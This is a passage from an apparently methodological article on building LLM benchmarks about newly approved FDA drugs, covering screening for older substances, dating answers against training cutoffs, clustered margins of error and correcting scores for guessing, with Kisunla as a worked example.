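These other products make up a large share of approvals. Pharmaceutical Outsourcing's *Horizon Lines*, a quarterly review of FDA approvals, covers 40 applications from the last three months of 2025. Only 24.4% were Type 1, the FDA's code for a new molecular entity. Another 36.6% were for biological products, a category that can include biosimilars. A builder who took every approval from that quarter would have filled nearly 40% of the benchmark with products in neither category. Biosimilars add to the problem, and the FDA approved a record number of them in 2024, according to *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases* (Eglovitch, 2026).

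New formulations are especially awkward because famous drugs get them more often. In *Approvals and Timing of New Formulations of Novel Drugs*, Gupta, Morten and colleagues (2022) followed 206 novel drugs that the FDA had approved as tablets or capsules between 1995 and 2010. By the end of 2021, 81 of them (39%) had at least one new formulation, counting combinations. The median delay was 4.6 years. Among drugs with yearly sales of at least $1 billion, 58% had a new formulation, compared with 28% of the others. The old drugs most likely to reappear under a new approval date are therefore probably the ones with the most text about them in training data.

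### Old substances on the novel list

Using only the FDA's list of novel drugs excludes most of these products, but not every substance on the list is new. The FDA notes that it classes some drugs as new molecular entities even though they are closely related to drugs it approved earlier. Some entries also combine a new ingredient with an old one.

The 2024 list has several examples, which de la Torre and Albericio (2025), in *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2024*, describe in their yearly review of approvals:

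- Exblifep, for urinary tract infections, pairs the new substance enmetazobactam with cefepime, an antibiotic that has been on the market for thirty years.
- Orlynvah, also for urinary tract infections, contains probenecid, an established gout drug. Its other ingredient delivers sulopenem, an antibiotic that Japanese researchers developed late in the last century.
- Alyftrek, for cystic fibrosis, contains tezacaftor, which was already part of a drug approved in 2018.
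- Yorvipath, a hormone replacement, contains the same hormone fragment as teriparatide, an osteoporosis drug from 2002, attached to a carrier.

A model could answer a question about allergic reactions to Exblifep from decades of text on cefepime, even if its training data ended long before 2024.

The 2025 list includes Keytruda Qlex, an injection that combines pembrolizumab with an enzyme that helps deliver it. The FDA first approved pembrolizumab in 2014, and it now treats many kinds of cancer. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* (de la Torre and Albericio, 2026) also mentions penpulimab, which China had approved in 2021 for a different cancer. Another 2025 approval, a two-drug treatment for ovarian cancer, contains defactinib, whose development had stopped in 2015 after a mid-stage trial.

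Drugs approved at nearly the same time can have very different histories. *Small-Molecule Drugs Approved by the FDA in 2025* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Grafapex (treosulfan) as approved on January 22 and Journavx (suzetrigine) on January 30. Treosulfan prepares patients for a stem-cell transplant. European regulators had approved it for this use in 2019, and oncologists in Europe had used it against ovarian cancer long before that. Suzetrigine is a painkiller with a new mechanism, and its structure first appeared in a patent application with a 2021 number. Its shorter history makes suzetrigine the much better choice for a benchmark.

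Earlier foreign approvals are common enough to need a separate check. According to *Advancing Health Through Innovation*, FDA's report on 2025, 32 of the year's 46 novel drugs reached the US market before any other. The remaining 14 may already have had an official label in another country that contained much the same facts.

### Old drugs in the answer key

Even when a benchmark starts from a list of newly approved drugs, its questions can be about older ones. One sample question in *TxAgent* describes a 60-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a past heart attack who already takes a beta-blocker, and asks which medicine to add. The answer is Altace (ramipril), which the FDA approved in 1991. The other options are sitagliptin, Katerzia and aspirin, so none of the four contains an ingredient that was new in 2024.

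*TxAgent* does not state which of its test sets this question comes from, but the question resembles the items in TreatmentPC, where older treatments appear alongside the new ones. One of the 2024 drugs, aprocitentan, is for high blood pressure. Another sample item asks whether a boy with alopecia areata, a form of hair loss, should avoid triamcinolone or Zocor. Both drugs have been in use for decades, but the FDA approved a drug for alopecia areata in 2024. In items like these, the 2024 filter selected the disease, not the drug.

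The vaccine set in ClinicBench is also based on an older product. The FDA approved Moderna's 2023–2024 formula in September 2023, but it had licensed the original vaccine in January 2022. A separate FDA center regulates vaccines, so they don't appear on the list of novel drugs, and a benchmark builder who started from that list would have left this one out.

### A screening procedure

The following steps would have caught all of these cases. They rely mainly on public FDA records and take perhaps half an hour per drug.

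1. Write down the exact version, stated cutoff and release date of every model, including any later training. Take the latest cutoff and add the margin, or use the release date if the cutoff is missing.
2. Download the FDA's yearly list of approvals and keep those after the line. FDA's *CY 2025 CDER New Molecular Entity (NME) Drug & Original BLA* list, for example, gives each product's application number, ingredients, company, approval date and use.
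3. Look up the application number in Drugs@FDA. Confirm that the date is that of the original approval and that the product is not a biosimilar.
4. Search Drugs@FDA for each active ingredient separately. If any ingredient has an earlier approval, drop the product, or restrict the questions to the new ingredient.
5. Look for close relatives under other names, such as a different salt, a fragment of a known hormone or an antibody carrying a familiar toxin. Mark these drugs so that their scores can be reported separately.
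6. Check whether another country approved the drug first. Drop it if that approval came before the line.
7. Save the label that the FDA approved on the first day and write the questions from that version, not from whatever DailyMed shows later.
8. After writing the questions, check that each answer depends on a fact about the new drug.

The second step excludes Iclusig, and the fourth excludes Keytruda Qlex. The vaccine is never on the list. Altace remains until the last step because it is introduced with the questions rather than with the drugs.

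Passing every step shows only that the drug had no earlier official label in the countries the builder checked. The builder needs to search separately for trial reports from before the approval.

### How many drugs are available

The FDA approved 50 novel drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025. Its list *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) had reached 46 by October 9, when the agency approved pritelivir for herpes infections in people with weakened immune systems, so the 2026 total will at least match that of 2025. Average annual approvals rose from 25 in 2000–2010 to 34 in 2011–2017 and about 50 in 2018–2024, according to de la Torre and Albericio's review of 2025.

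The number a builder can use is much smaller. Suppose the most recent model in a comparison has a cutoff at the end of December 2025. With a three-month margin, the date line falls at the start of April 2026. The FDA approved about five novel drugs a month in 2026, so roughly 31 would have been available by October 9. If three in ten had earlier approvals abroad, as in 2025, excluding them would leave about 22.

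Adding products from the center that handles vaccines would not help much. That center approved 24 license applications in 2024 and only nine in 2025, and the 2024 figure includes blood tests and software.

A benchmark builder can wait for more approvals, but newer models will come out in the meantime. Leaving out the newest models allows an earlier date line, so more drugs qualify, but it makes the comparison less interesting.

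### Why more questions cannot replace more drugs

Writing dozens of questions about each of so few drugs makes the benchmark look more precise than it is. GPT-4o answered 76.4% of the 3,168 multiple-choice questions in DrugPC correctly. If the questions were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.764 × 0.236 / 3,168), or about 1.5 percentage points.

But questions about the same drug tend to go right or wrong together, since one leaked article can help with many of them. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in each household, and their usual correction works here too:

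effective number of questions = total questions / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of questions per drug and ρ is the correlation between answers to questions on the same drug. The correlation is 0 if the answers are independent and 1 if a model gets either all the questions on a drug right or all of them wrong.

*TxAgent* reports neither the number of drugs in DrugPC nor this correlation, so both values here are assumed. With 50 drugs, there are about 63 questions on each. A correlation of 0.1 then gives a divisor of about 7.2, so the 3,168 questions carry as much information as about 440 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 1.5 to 4 points. The margin would be about 3 points with a correlation of 0.05 and 5.4 with 0.2.

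The next table keeps the score at 76.4% and the correlation at 0.1 and varies the design:

| Drugs | Questions per drug | Total questions | Equivalent independent questions | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20 | 440 | about 150 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | about 260 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | about 340 | 4.5 |
| 50 | about 63 | 3,168 | about 440 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | about 530 | 3.6 |

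Going from 20 to 63 questions per drug triples the work but narrows the margin of error by only half a point. At this correlation, 50 drugs can never give more information than 500 independent questions, however many questions the builder adds, because the ceiling is the number of drugs divided by ρ. A hundred drugs with ten questions each give a smaller margin than 50 drugs with 63. Ten to twenty good questions per drug are therefore enough for an overall score, and beyond that the effort is better spent finding more drugs. A builder who wants separate scores for dosage, warnings and other topics may need more questions per drug.

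Large differences between systems remain after the correction. TxAgent scored 93.8% on DrugPC, more than 17 points above GPT-4o, a gap too large for any plausible correlation to explain. Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.1%, only 1.3 points below GPT-4o, which is very little evidence about which model is better. Because both models answered the same questions, the right check is to calculate the difference in their scores for each drug and see how much it varies across drugs.

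A builder can estimate the margin for a real benchmark without assuming a correlation. A computer can draw a new set of drugs at random from the list, allowing repeats, keep all the questions on each drug together, and recalculate the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the scores gives the margin.

Drugs can also be related. Six of the 2025 approvals treat non-small cell lung cancer and three treat hereditary angioedema, a rare swelling disorder, so one review article could help with several of them. Where that seems likely, the builder should draw the related drugs as one group, which widens the margin further.

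## Finding what was public before approval

A model's training data may still contain a lot about a drug that passes the date screen, because companies publish much of the evidence before approval. This evidence becomes public in stages, from the first patent application to the label.

### Patents, names and trial registrations

The first public record of a drug is usually a patent application, which patent offices publish about 18 months after the first filing. It shows the drug's structure and intended uses, but often lists the drug without a name among hundreds of similar compounds.

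Next, the company requests a generic name from the World Health Organization (WHO), usually once early trials in people look encouraging. The WHO publishes proposed names twice a year, with each substance's structure or amino acid sequence and its broad class. Serafini, Cargnin and colleagues (2021) analyzed 3,456 substances named since 2000 in *What's in a Name?* and note that these lists are sometimes the first public disclosure of a molecule. The median time from the final name to approval was four years for small molecules and five for antibodies, and the proposed name comes out about a year before the final one. Earlier documents use a company code, so a search for the generic name alone will miss them.

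Companies register trials on ClinicalTrials.gov at about the time they enroll the first patients. An entry typically gives the disease, the minimum age and the doses, often years before there are any results.

The results themselves reach the registry late. *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017* (Kaplan, Koong and Irvin, 2023) examined the 46 novel drugs approved that year. On average, a drug had 5.8 registered studies completed before approval, but only 1.4 of them had results on the registry by then. Nine drugs had no results there by approval. The paper counted only registry postings, so some of the missing results may have been in journals or conference abstracts.

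### Announcements, abstracts and journal reports

Publicly traded companies usually announce the main result of a large trial within weeks of learning it. Conference abstracts add some detail, and the journal article adds the dosing schedule, a description of the patients and a table of side effects.

*Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* (Lythgoe, Desai and colleagues, 2022) compared publication and approval dates for 89 new cancer drugs that both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved between 2010 and 2019. The journal report of the main trial came out a median of 45 days before FDA approval. A quarter of the reports appeared more than 288 days before approval, and another quarter appeared more than 56 days after it.

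A benchmark builder can use these figures to choose drugs. If the FDA approved a cancer drug at least nine and a half months after a model's cutoff, the chance that the main report also came after the cutoff is about three in four. If the gap is only three months, the chance is not much better than even. The odds are probably worse in other fields, because cancer drugs often get faster reviews. Conference abstracts, which Lythgoe and colleagues did not count, lower the odds further.

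Smaller supporting trials can take much longer to be published. *Publication statuses of clinical trials supporting FDA-approved immune checkpoint inhibitors* reports a median of 2.3 years from approval to full publication for the trials behind a set of cancer drugs, with phase 1 trials slower than later ones. Label facts that come from these smaller trials, such as how a meal changes the amount of drug in the blood, are therefore more likely to be new at approval.

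### Briefing papers and approvals abroad

For some drugs, the FDA asks a panel of outside experts for advice before it decides. The agency and the company each prepare a briefing paper, and the FDA publishes both a few days before the panel meets. These papers can contain more trial data than the journal report, but they usually appear only weeks or months before approval, so they matter mainly for models whose training cutoff falls between the papers' publication and the approval.

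An earlier approval abroad also puts a drug's label on record, but such approvals are rare for cancer drugs. Of the 89 drugs that Lythgoe and colleagues studied, the FDA approved 85 before Europe did, and the median gap was 241 days. One of the four exceptions, trabectedin, had been approved in Europe eight years before the FDA approved it. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, which covers drugs that both agencies approved between 2013 and 2023, reports that Europe approved some drugs as much as eleven years earlier.

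Drugs for rare diseases need particular care. *International comparison of availability for orphan drugs* compared the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea, and found that when the United States was not the first to approve a drug, it followed after a median of 20 months. Japanese approvals need checking as well as European ones, since Aksoyalp and colleagues list two drugs from 2024, vadadustat and nemolizumab, that Japan had approved first.

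### When the facts about Kisunla became public

*TxAgent* uses Kisunla (donanemab), an antibody for Alzheimer's disease, to show how its system handles a drug "beyond the training data of its base LLMs", which ends in December 2023. When asked for the dosage, the system retrieves it from FDA records.

Donanemab's main trial results were public before the cutoff, although its label was not. *Donanemab in Early Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease* (Sims, Zimmer and colleagues, 2023) reported the results online on July 17, 2023, more than five months before the cutoff. The FDA approved the drug 351 days later, on July 2, 2024, according to *Advancements in Pharmacological Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease*.

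The dosage was also public before approval. On October 25, 2023, the medical news site Healio (2023) reported that patients in the trial received 700 mg every four weeks for the first three doses and 1,400 mg every four weeks after that. The label has the same schedule. Llama 3.1 8B may not have retained it, and even if it did, it might have failed a question that used only the brand name. But the approval date can't establish that the answer was missing from the model's training data.

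### The Kisunla label, section by section

The original label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Kisunla, dates from July 2024. Its main warning is about amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA), which are areas of swelling (ARIA-E) or small bleeds that show up on brain scans. The label omits sections 7, 9, 10 and 15. The table compares facts from the remaining sections with what was public at the end of 2023.

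| Section | Fact in the label | Public by the end of 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning | Two copies of the APOE ε4 gene variant raise the risk of ARIA | Yes |
| 1 | For mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia | Yes, as the trial's population |
| 2 | 700 mg for three doses, then 1,400 mg | Yes |
| 2 | Consider stopping when little amyloid plaque remains | Yes, as a rule of the trial |
| 2 | MRI scans before the 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 7th infusions | Apparently not |
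| 2 | Dilute to 4–10 mg/mL; keep refrigerated for up to 72 hours | Apparently not |
| 3 | Vials of 350 mg in 20 mL | Apparently not |
| 4 | Not for patients with a serious allergy to the drug | Apparently not, but easy to guess |
| 5 | ARIA-E in 24% of patients, infusion reactions in 9% | Yes |
| 6 | Serious intestinal obstruction in three patients, none on placebo | Apparently not |
| 8 | Mean age of 73 in the trial | Yes |
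| 11 | Type of antibody and its target | Yes |
| 11 | Inactive ingredients and acidity | Apparently not |
| 12 | Half-life of about 12.1 days | Nearly |
| 12 | 87% of patients developed antibodies against the drug | Nearly |
| 13 | No animal studies of cancer or fertility | Apparently not |
| 14 | Benefit of 2.92 points on a 144-point scale | Yes |
| 16 | Packaging and storage of the vials | Apparently not |
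| 17 | What to tell patients | The risks, but not the wording |

"Apparently not" is based on a limited search of the trial's abstract and of reviews and news from 2021 to 2023, so the fact may have been published before the label. The most likely earlier source is the trial protocol, which the journal published as a supplement and which may well cover scans and infusions.

Most of what a doctor would want to know was already public. The trial's abstract gives the main result to two decimal places, and *Anti-Amyloid Immunotherapies for Alzheimer's Disease*, a review from July 2023, describes the antibody and its target. The new facts seem to be mostly those a pharmacist needs to prepare the infusion. A benchmark limited to such facts would leak less, but it would test a narrow and rather dull part of medicine. The MRI schedule is the best exception because it is new and important for safety.

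For the two facts marked "nearly", whether the answer has leaked depends on the form of the question. *Donanemab for Alzheimer's Disease*, a review from December 2022, gives a half-life of 10 days at one of the higher doses tested. *Targeting Amyloid Pathology in Early Alzheimer's* summarizes a later analysis that gave 11.8 days. If the options are 3, 12, 30 and 60 days, either figure is enough to pick the right one. A free-text question that accepts only 12.1 days would rule out both figures, but it would test for more precision than any doctor needs.

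About 90% of patients in one early trial and 98% in another had antibodies against the drug, compared with 87% in the label. Here too, the older figures would be enough to answer most multiple-choice questions.

Small differences like these can also help show where an answer came from. Sims and colleagues reported 205 patients with ARIA-E, while the label lists 201, and both give a rate of 24% after rounding. A model that gives the count as 205 has probably drawn on their trial report.

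The most useful questions cover points where the FDA label differs from the trial. For example, the trial selected patients using brain scans for two proteins, amyloid and tau, but the label requires doctors to confirm only amyloid. A model trained on reports of the trial but not on the label might well answer that patients need both tests, so the question separates source leakage from fact leakage.

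More information became public between the cutoff and the approval. *ARIA Insights from the Donanemab Trials*, a 2024 conference abstract, lists small bleeds on an earlier scan among the risk factors for ARIA-E, as the label later did. The FDA's outside experts discussed the drug on June 10, 2024. For a model with a cutoff in mid-June, several more rows of the table might change to "yes", but the drug would still count as new by its approval date.

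### Drugs with a thinner record

Donanemab had an unusually full record, because a treatment for Alzheimer's disease attracts attention long before approval. The record varies widely among the drugs approved in 2017 that Kaplan and colleagues list. The registry held 165 studies of Ozempic (semaglutide), the diabetes drug, and only two of Macrilen (macimorelin), a drink that doctors use to test adults for growth hormone deficiency. The gap was smaller at the time of approval, because the count dates from December 2022 and includes studies that began after Ozempic became famous.

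The full journal report on Macrilen's main trial appeared in 2018, after the FDA approved the drug in December 2017. A model with a training cutoff just before the approval would have had few places to learn the trial's results. But a journal had published an earlier trial in 2013, so a benchmark builder would have to check each answer against that earlier report.

Vabomere also had just two registered studies, but its public record was not thin, because it contains the old antibiotic meropenem.

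### Uses and contraindications

Some kinds of facts spread more widely than others, even for the same drug. In *LABEL* (November 2026), Rayeed, Stewart and Ma compared drugs' indications (the conditions they treat) with their contraindications (the conditions that make them unsafe). For each of 574 drugs from PrimeKG, a large database of medical facts, they randomly chose three indications and three contraindications. They then searched the drug's Wikipedia article and 40 research-paper abstracts for the names of those conditions.

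The two sources together named 29.0% of the indications and 15.9% of the contraindications. The odds of a fact being named (the share named divided by the share not named) were about 0.41 for indications and 0.19 for contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues compared facts within each drug, so that famous drugs did not distort the result, and calculated an odds ratio of 2.19. In the FDA labels, which they found for 472 of the drugs, the ratio was 1.05, so the labels covered both kinds of fact about equally.

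Rayeed and colleagues also tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on closed-book questions with five options, where random guessing would average 20%. Accuracy on indications rose from 31.5% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 49.8% for the largest (14 billion). Accuracy on contraindications rose only from 22.2% to 27.2%.

This suggests that facts leak unevenly. If new drugs follow the same pattern, a model is more likely to correctly state what a drug treats than who must avoid it, and a larger model will outperform a smaller one mainly on questions about what a drug treats. A single score covering both kinds of question would hide this difference.

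However, Rayeed and colleagues chose drugs for having enough entries in PrimeKG and a long enough Wikipedia article, not for being new, so most had probably been on the market for years. They also lacked Qwen2.5's training data, so the link between text coverage and accuracy is only a correlation. Coverage can't fully explain accuracy, because even on facts that Wikipedia mentioned, the largest model scored 84.2% for indications and 40.0% for contraindications. A low score on contraindications may therefore mean that the model learned them poorly, not that they were missing from its training data.

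The finding also doesn't extend to all safety information. The abstract of donanemab's main trial reported the rates of ARIA-E and infusion reactions alongside the benefits. Side effects that a trial counts are likely to leak along with its results, but a rule about who must not take the drug may first appear in the label.

### Dating each answer

A single label mixes old and new facts, so each answer needs its own date. This is the date of the earliest public document from which someone could have answered the question. A builder can find it as follows.

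1. Write the answer as a full statement, no more precise than the question requires. "The half-life is about 12 days" and "the half-life is 12.1 days" can have different dates.
2. List every name for the drug and its trials. For Kisunla these include donanemab, the company code LY3002813, the trial name TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 and the registry number NCT04437511, which appears in the label itself.
3. Collect the main documents from before approval: registry entries, announcements, conference abstracts, journal reports with their supplements, briefing papers and foreign labels. Read each one against the whole label, since a single trial report can date a dozen answers.
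4. Record when each document first became public. Online publication can precede the printed issue by weeks, and a registry entry may have changed since, so use the version history to see when the fact was added.
5. Mark each answer as exact, near or not found, and save the sentence that supports the mark. For a multiple-choice question, "near" means that the older figure points to the correct option.
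6. Compare the date with the cutoff of every model in the test, including the margin. Treat near matches as public. Where the search found nothing, use the date of the label, but mark it as provisional.
7. Remove the questions with public answers from the main score, or rewrite them around a detail that was new. They can still serve as a comparison set.

Kisunla also shows why a builder should save the first label. Pharmacy Times' *Donanemab-azbt receives FDA label update with new dosing for Alzheimer disease* reports that the FDA later approved a different schedule for Kisunla, and Epocrates' *Kisunla donanemab-azbt*, a prescribing reference entry, now lists a first dose of 350 mg. A builder who copied the current label would mark 700 mg wrong, although it was the correct first dose in 2024. The new schedule also needs its own date, earlier than that of the revised label, because Eli Lilly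 had already presented the trial behind it in October 2024.

The "not found" mark is the weak point of the procedure because nobody can search everything and some reports are behind paywalls. A second person should repeat the search for a sample of the answers marked "not found", without seeing the first result. If that person finds earlier sources for two out of 20, roughly a tenth of all the supposedly new answers were probably public before approval. If a model's training data is open, the benchmark's builder can search it directly.

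## Writing questions that cannot be answered without the label

Carefully dating every answer doesn't ensure good questions, because a model may be able to guess a fact that was new on the day of approval. Guessing probably accounts for a large share of the closed-book scores on existing drug benchmarks.

### Where the clues come from

Aprocitentan, a blood-pressure drug from the FDA's 2024 list, shows the common kinds of clue:

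| Clue | Question | How a model can answer without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Weak wrong options | Do patients take aprocitentan as a daily tablet, a weekly infusion, eye drops or an inhaled powder? | Most long-term blood-pressure drugs are tablets |
| Name ending | What does aprocitentan block? | "-entan" marks drugs that block endothelin receptors |
| Warning shared by a class | What is the boxed warning about? | Older "-entan" drugs have a boxed warning about harm to an unborn child |
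| Standard label wording | Is the drug safe and effective in children? | Labels of drugs for adults routinely state that this has "not been established" |

A language model that writes questions may not make the wrong options plausible unless it is told to. *TxAgent* prints an outline of the prompt that GPT-4o received for questions about a single drug. The outline includes an instruction to write varied questions that the supplied label section can answer, but none to make the wrong options plausible. The outline for TreatmentPC is better in this respect, since it suggests wrong options that treat the disease but don't suit the patient.

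### High scores on drugs the models should not know

On DrugPC, GPT-4o scored 76.4% closed-book and Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.1%. Random guessing would score about 25%. Both models have stated cutoffs in late 2023, before the FDA approved the drugs.

The developers also ran an open-ended version, in which the model first wrote an answer without seeing the options, then received that answer together with the options and picked one. GPT-4o fell to 66.3% and Llama 3.1 70B to 52.8%. The two models had done equally well when they saw the options from the start, so Llama had apparently relied on them more.

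Even 66.3% includes some guessing, because the second step brings the options back. For example, a model may write only that patients with liver disease need a lower dose. If just one option is lower than the usual dose, this vague answer is enough to pick it.

GPT-4o also scored higher when questions used a drug's generic name (77.3% on GenericPC) than when they used its brand name (about 70% on BrandPC). The BrandPC figure is calculated from the variance that *TxAgent* reports across the three versions. The gap could come from endings such as "-entan", which indicate a drug's class, or from trial reports published before approval, which use the generic name.

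Another experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence of guessing. TxAgent normally retrieves label text through its FDA tools. The developers replaced these tools with a language model that received only the tool's description and TxAgent's request, and had to produce the output from memory. TxAgent still scored 68.7% on DrugPC with Llama 3.1 8B as the substitute and 72.7% with GPT-4o, compared with 93.8% with the real tools. The developers had instructed the substitute models not to answer when they lacked the knowledge. Some correct answers may have come from trial reports, but a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B is unlikely to have retained that much about drugs that were not yet approved. Fine-tuning on older labels may also have helped TxAgent by teaching it what labels usually contain.

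### Right answers about the wrong drug

DescriptionPC replaces the drug's name with a description. Llama 3.1 70B chose the right option for 85.3% of its questions, but only 20.1% counted as correct when the model also had to name a drug that fit. The published figures make it possible to calculate how much naming the drug helped, assuming that they all come from the same run:

| Model | Right option | Acceptable name | Both | Right option when the name was acceptable | Right option when it was not |
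|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.3% | 23.6% | 20.1% | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 55.8% | 48.2% | 86% | 85% |

Both models did about as well on drugs they had failed to identify as on those they had identified. But TxAgent, which could look up the drug it had named, did better when the name was acceptable (94%) than when it was not (85%).

The 20.1% does not measure leakage either, because a model with no knowledge of the 2024 drugs could score well above zero. The developers accepted every drug that fit the description, including similar older ones, so a model could get credit for naming a drug from the 1990s and then choosing an option that was true of the whole class.

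DescriptionPC is probably easier to guess than the full DrugPC set, because the developers kept only the questions that people could still answer from a description, and the description supplies facts about the drug. A guessing rate of 85% would therefore be too high for all 3,168 DrugPC questions.

### The same models on two kinds of question

ClinicBench shows how much the format matters. Liu and colleagues tested 22 models on both of its emerging-drug sets. Scores ranged from 41.3% to 63.8% on the pharmacology questions and from 45.5% to 56.5% on the vaccine interactions. Random guessing would average 25% on the four-option pharmacology questions and 50% on the yes-or-no interaction items, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

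Even the weakest model scored 16 points above chance on pharmacology, but no model scored clearly above chance on interactions. With 200 items, random guessing would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, and all 22 interaction scores fall in that range. Knowing which drugs suppress the immune system should have helped, but the models apparently made little use of that knowledge.

Liu and colleagues conclude that current models can't handle new drugs. The interaction scores fit that conclusion, but the pharmacology scores don't. One likely reason is that the interaction items use the same question for every drug and have no implausible options to rule out. A model that always answers "no" gets exactly 50%, which is easy to recognize as chance. Leakage may also have raised the pharmacology scores, since many of those drugs were not new.

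### Old drugs without options

Xiong and colleagues report that models answering FDARxBench questions without the label averaged only 22% on single-section questions and 34% on two-section ones. Given the right passages, the models scored 65% to 82% on the two-section questions. The scores without the label were low even though leakage should be greater than on DrugPC. FDARxBench's 700 labels cover old drugs as well as new ones, and many had been online for years.

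In closed-book tests, Llama 3.3 70B answered 24% of FDARxBench's single-section questions correctly, while the closely related Llama 3.1 70B got 75% on DrugPC, which covers drugs it should not have known. The main difference is that FDARxBench asks for free text, while DrugPC gives answer options. FDARxBench also has different questions and strict grading, so the options can't explain the whole gap. But the format clearly did more to keep closed-book scores down than the novelty of the drugs did.

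Oddly, the two-section questions had higher closed-book scores, although they were meant to be harder. This is probably because longer questions contain more clues. One example question in the generation prompt asks why pregnant patients must not take a drug for postmenopausal osteoporosis. A pharmacist could give a reasonable answer without knowing which drug it was.

Xiong and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove questions that stated their own answer, were trivial or had other serious flaws. Its judgments of question quality matched the human consensus for only 8 of 20 single-section questions and 14 of 20 two-section questions. A filter like this can reduce the number of questions to review, but people still have to read the ones that remain.

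### Correcting a score for guessing

The standard correction assumes that a model knows the answers to some share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a probability g of guessing right. Its accuracy a is then k + (1 − k)g, which rearranges to:

k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

For GPT-4o's 76.4% on DrugPC, the result depends heavily on g:

| Guessing rate g | Share known k |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.69 |
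| 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 |

The guessing rate, g, has to be measured, not assumed to be the 0.25 expected from picking at random among four options. If g were 0.25, GPT-4o would have known 69% of the answers about drugs approved after its training data ended. That is hard to believe, even though much of the Kisunla label was public early, so the true guessing rate must be a good deal higher.

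The formula makes the strong assumption that a model has either learned an answer completely or not at all, and that it never misses one it has learned. It also assumes that the guessing rate is the same for the questions the model has learned as for the others. In practice, a model has often learned enough to rule out two options, and the formula cannot classify this as knowledge or guessing. A model can also have learned a wrong answer. If it has learned the dose from a trial and the FDA approved a different one, it will do worse than guessing on that question. If this happens often, k can be negative.

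Correction also magnifies errors. With about 50 drugs and a modest correlation between questions on the same drug, the margin of error on the 76.4% was around 4 points. Dividing by 1 − g increases that to 5 points when g is 0.25 and 10 points when it is 0.60. Any error in g adds to this. Near 0.60, each point of error in g changes k by about 1.5 points. Correction therefore can't fix a test that is very easy to guess, and improving the questions helps more than refining the formula.

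### Measuring the guessing rate

A builder can estimate g by giving the model each question with some of the information removed. In the simplest version, the model gets only the answer options. A score above chance means the right options stand out, perhaps because they are longer or more precise than the others.

The next step is to restore the question but replace the drug's name with an invented one. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide a ready design for this in *What's in a Name? Morphological Shortcuts by LLMs in Pharmacology*. They took 655 standard name parts, such as "-cillin", and used three names for each. For "-cillin", these were the real drug ampicillin, the invented name dimicillin, which keeps the real ending, and the nonsense word dimiglimto. Ten models then chose between the definition of the drug class, two unrelated definitions and "non-existent drug". The models chose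 the class definition much more often for invented names with a real ending than for nonsense words, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

Mo and colleagues also tested which parts of a drug's name three small models used to interpret it, by changing the beginning, the ending or both in the names of 653 real drugs. On the multiple-choice task, OLMo 3 7B relied mainly on the ending for 120 drugs and on the whole name for 115. The counts were 206 and 157 for Qwen2.5 7B, and 204 and 152 for Meditron3 7B, a medical version of Qwen2.5. With the real names, OLMo favored the right definition 87% of the time for the first group and 88% for the second, Qwen 93% for both, and Meditron3 92% and 94%. A correct answer therefore gives almost no indication of whether the model used knowledge of the specific drug or only the ending of its name.

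A third version replaces the name with the drug's class, such as "an endothelin receptor blocker for high blood pressure". This captures warnings and other facts that the whole class shares. The description must fit several drugs, or the model may work out which one it is. Mohan and Karaletsos (2025) ran into this problem in *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* when they tried to hide disease names. The model recognized the disease from its description in a standard disease catalog, so they listed only the biological entities directly linked to it, 1.2 on average.

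Here is how the results might look for one model. The scores are invented:

| What the model sees | Score | Likely reason for the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 35% | Clues in the options (chance is 25%) |
| Question with a nonsense name | 50% | Clues in the question, standard wording |
| Question with an invented name and the real ending | 60% | The ending |
| Question with the class in place of the name | 65% | Facts shared by the class |
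| Question with the real name | 76% | Knowledge of the drug itself |

To detect knowledge of the drug itself, the builder should set g to 0.65, which gives a k of 0.31. Setting g to chance would give a k of 0.68.

Some details can spoil the measurement:

- A model may refuse to answer about a drug it has never heard of. This lowers g and makes k too high. The prompt should describe the drug as newly approved and require a choice, and it should be the same for every version.
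- Results vary with the invented beginning. Mo and colleagues used ten for each drug and searched the web to check that no real drug had the name.
- The new name has to replace the old one everywhere, including in the options.
- The guessing rate differs between models, so one model's g can't correct another's score.

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ, the Glianorex, with its own textbooks and multiple-choice questions. The answers could not have been in any model's training data, so the researchers could separate memorized knowledge from the ability to reason through a test. A benchmark builder could do the same with an invented drug label, and any closed-book score would come entirely from guessing. However, a model would probably write the label, as GPT-4 wrote the textbook for an earlier version of the Glianorex study, *Multiple Choice Questions and Large Languages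 Models* (2024). A model's invented facts are likely to resemble what other models would generate, and so be easier to guess than the facts in a real label.

Another check is to replace the correct option with "None of the other answers". *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, a news report from The Decoder, describes a study that did this to 100 medical exam questions. A clinical expert confirmed that the new option was the only right choice in 68 of them. A model that knows a label should be able to reject three wrong doses as easily as it picks the right one. This check doesn't give a value for g, but a large drop in accuracy suggests that the model relied on recognizing a plausible option.

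These tests also help find individual weak questions. For example, a builder could replace the drug's name in each question with a nonsense name, give the questions to five models, and rewrite those that at least four get right. If the models guessed independently among four options, this would flag under 2% of good questions by accident. In practice, models tend to make the same guesses, but a question that most of them can guess needs rewriting anyway. The five should not be among the models that the benchmark will later compare, because the screening removes questions that they happened to get right.

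### Choosing facts from the label

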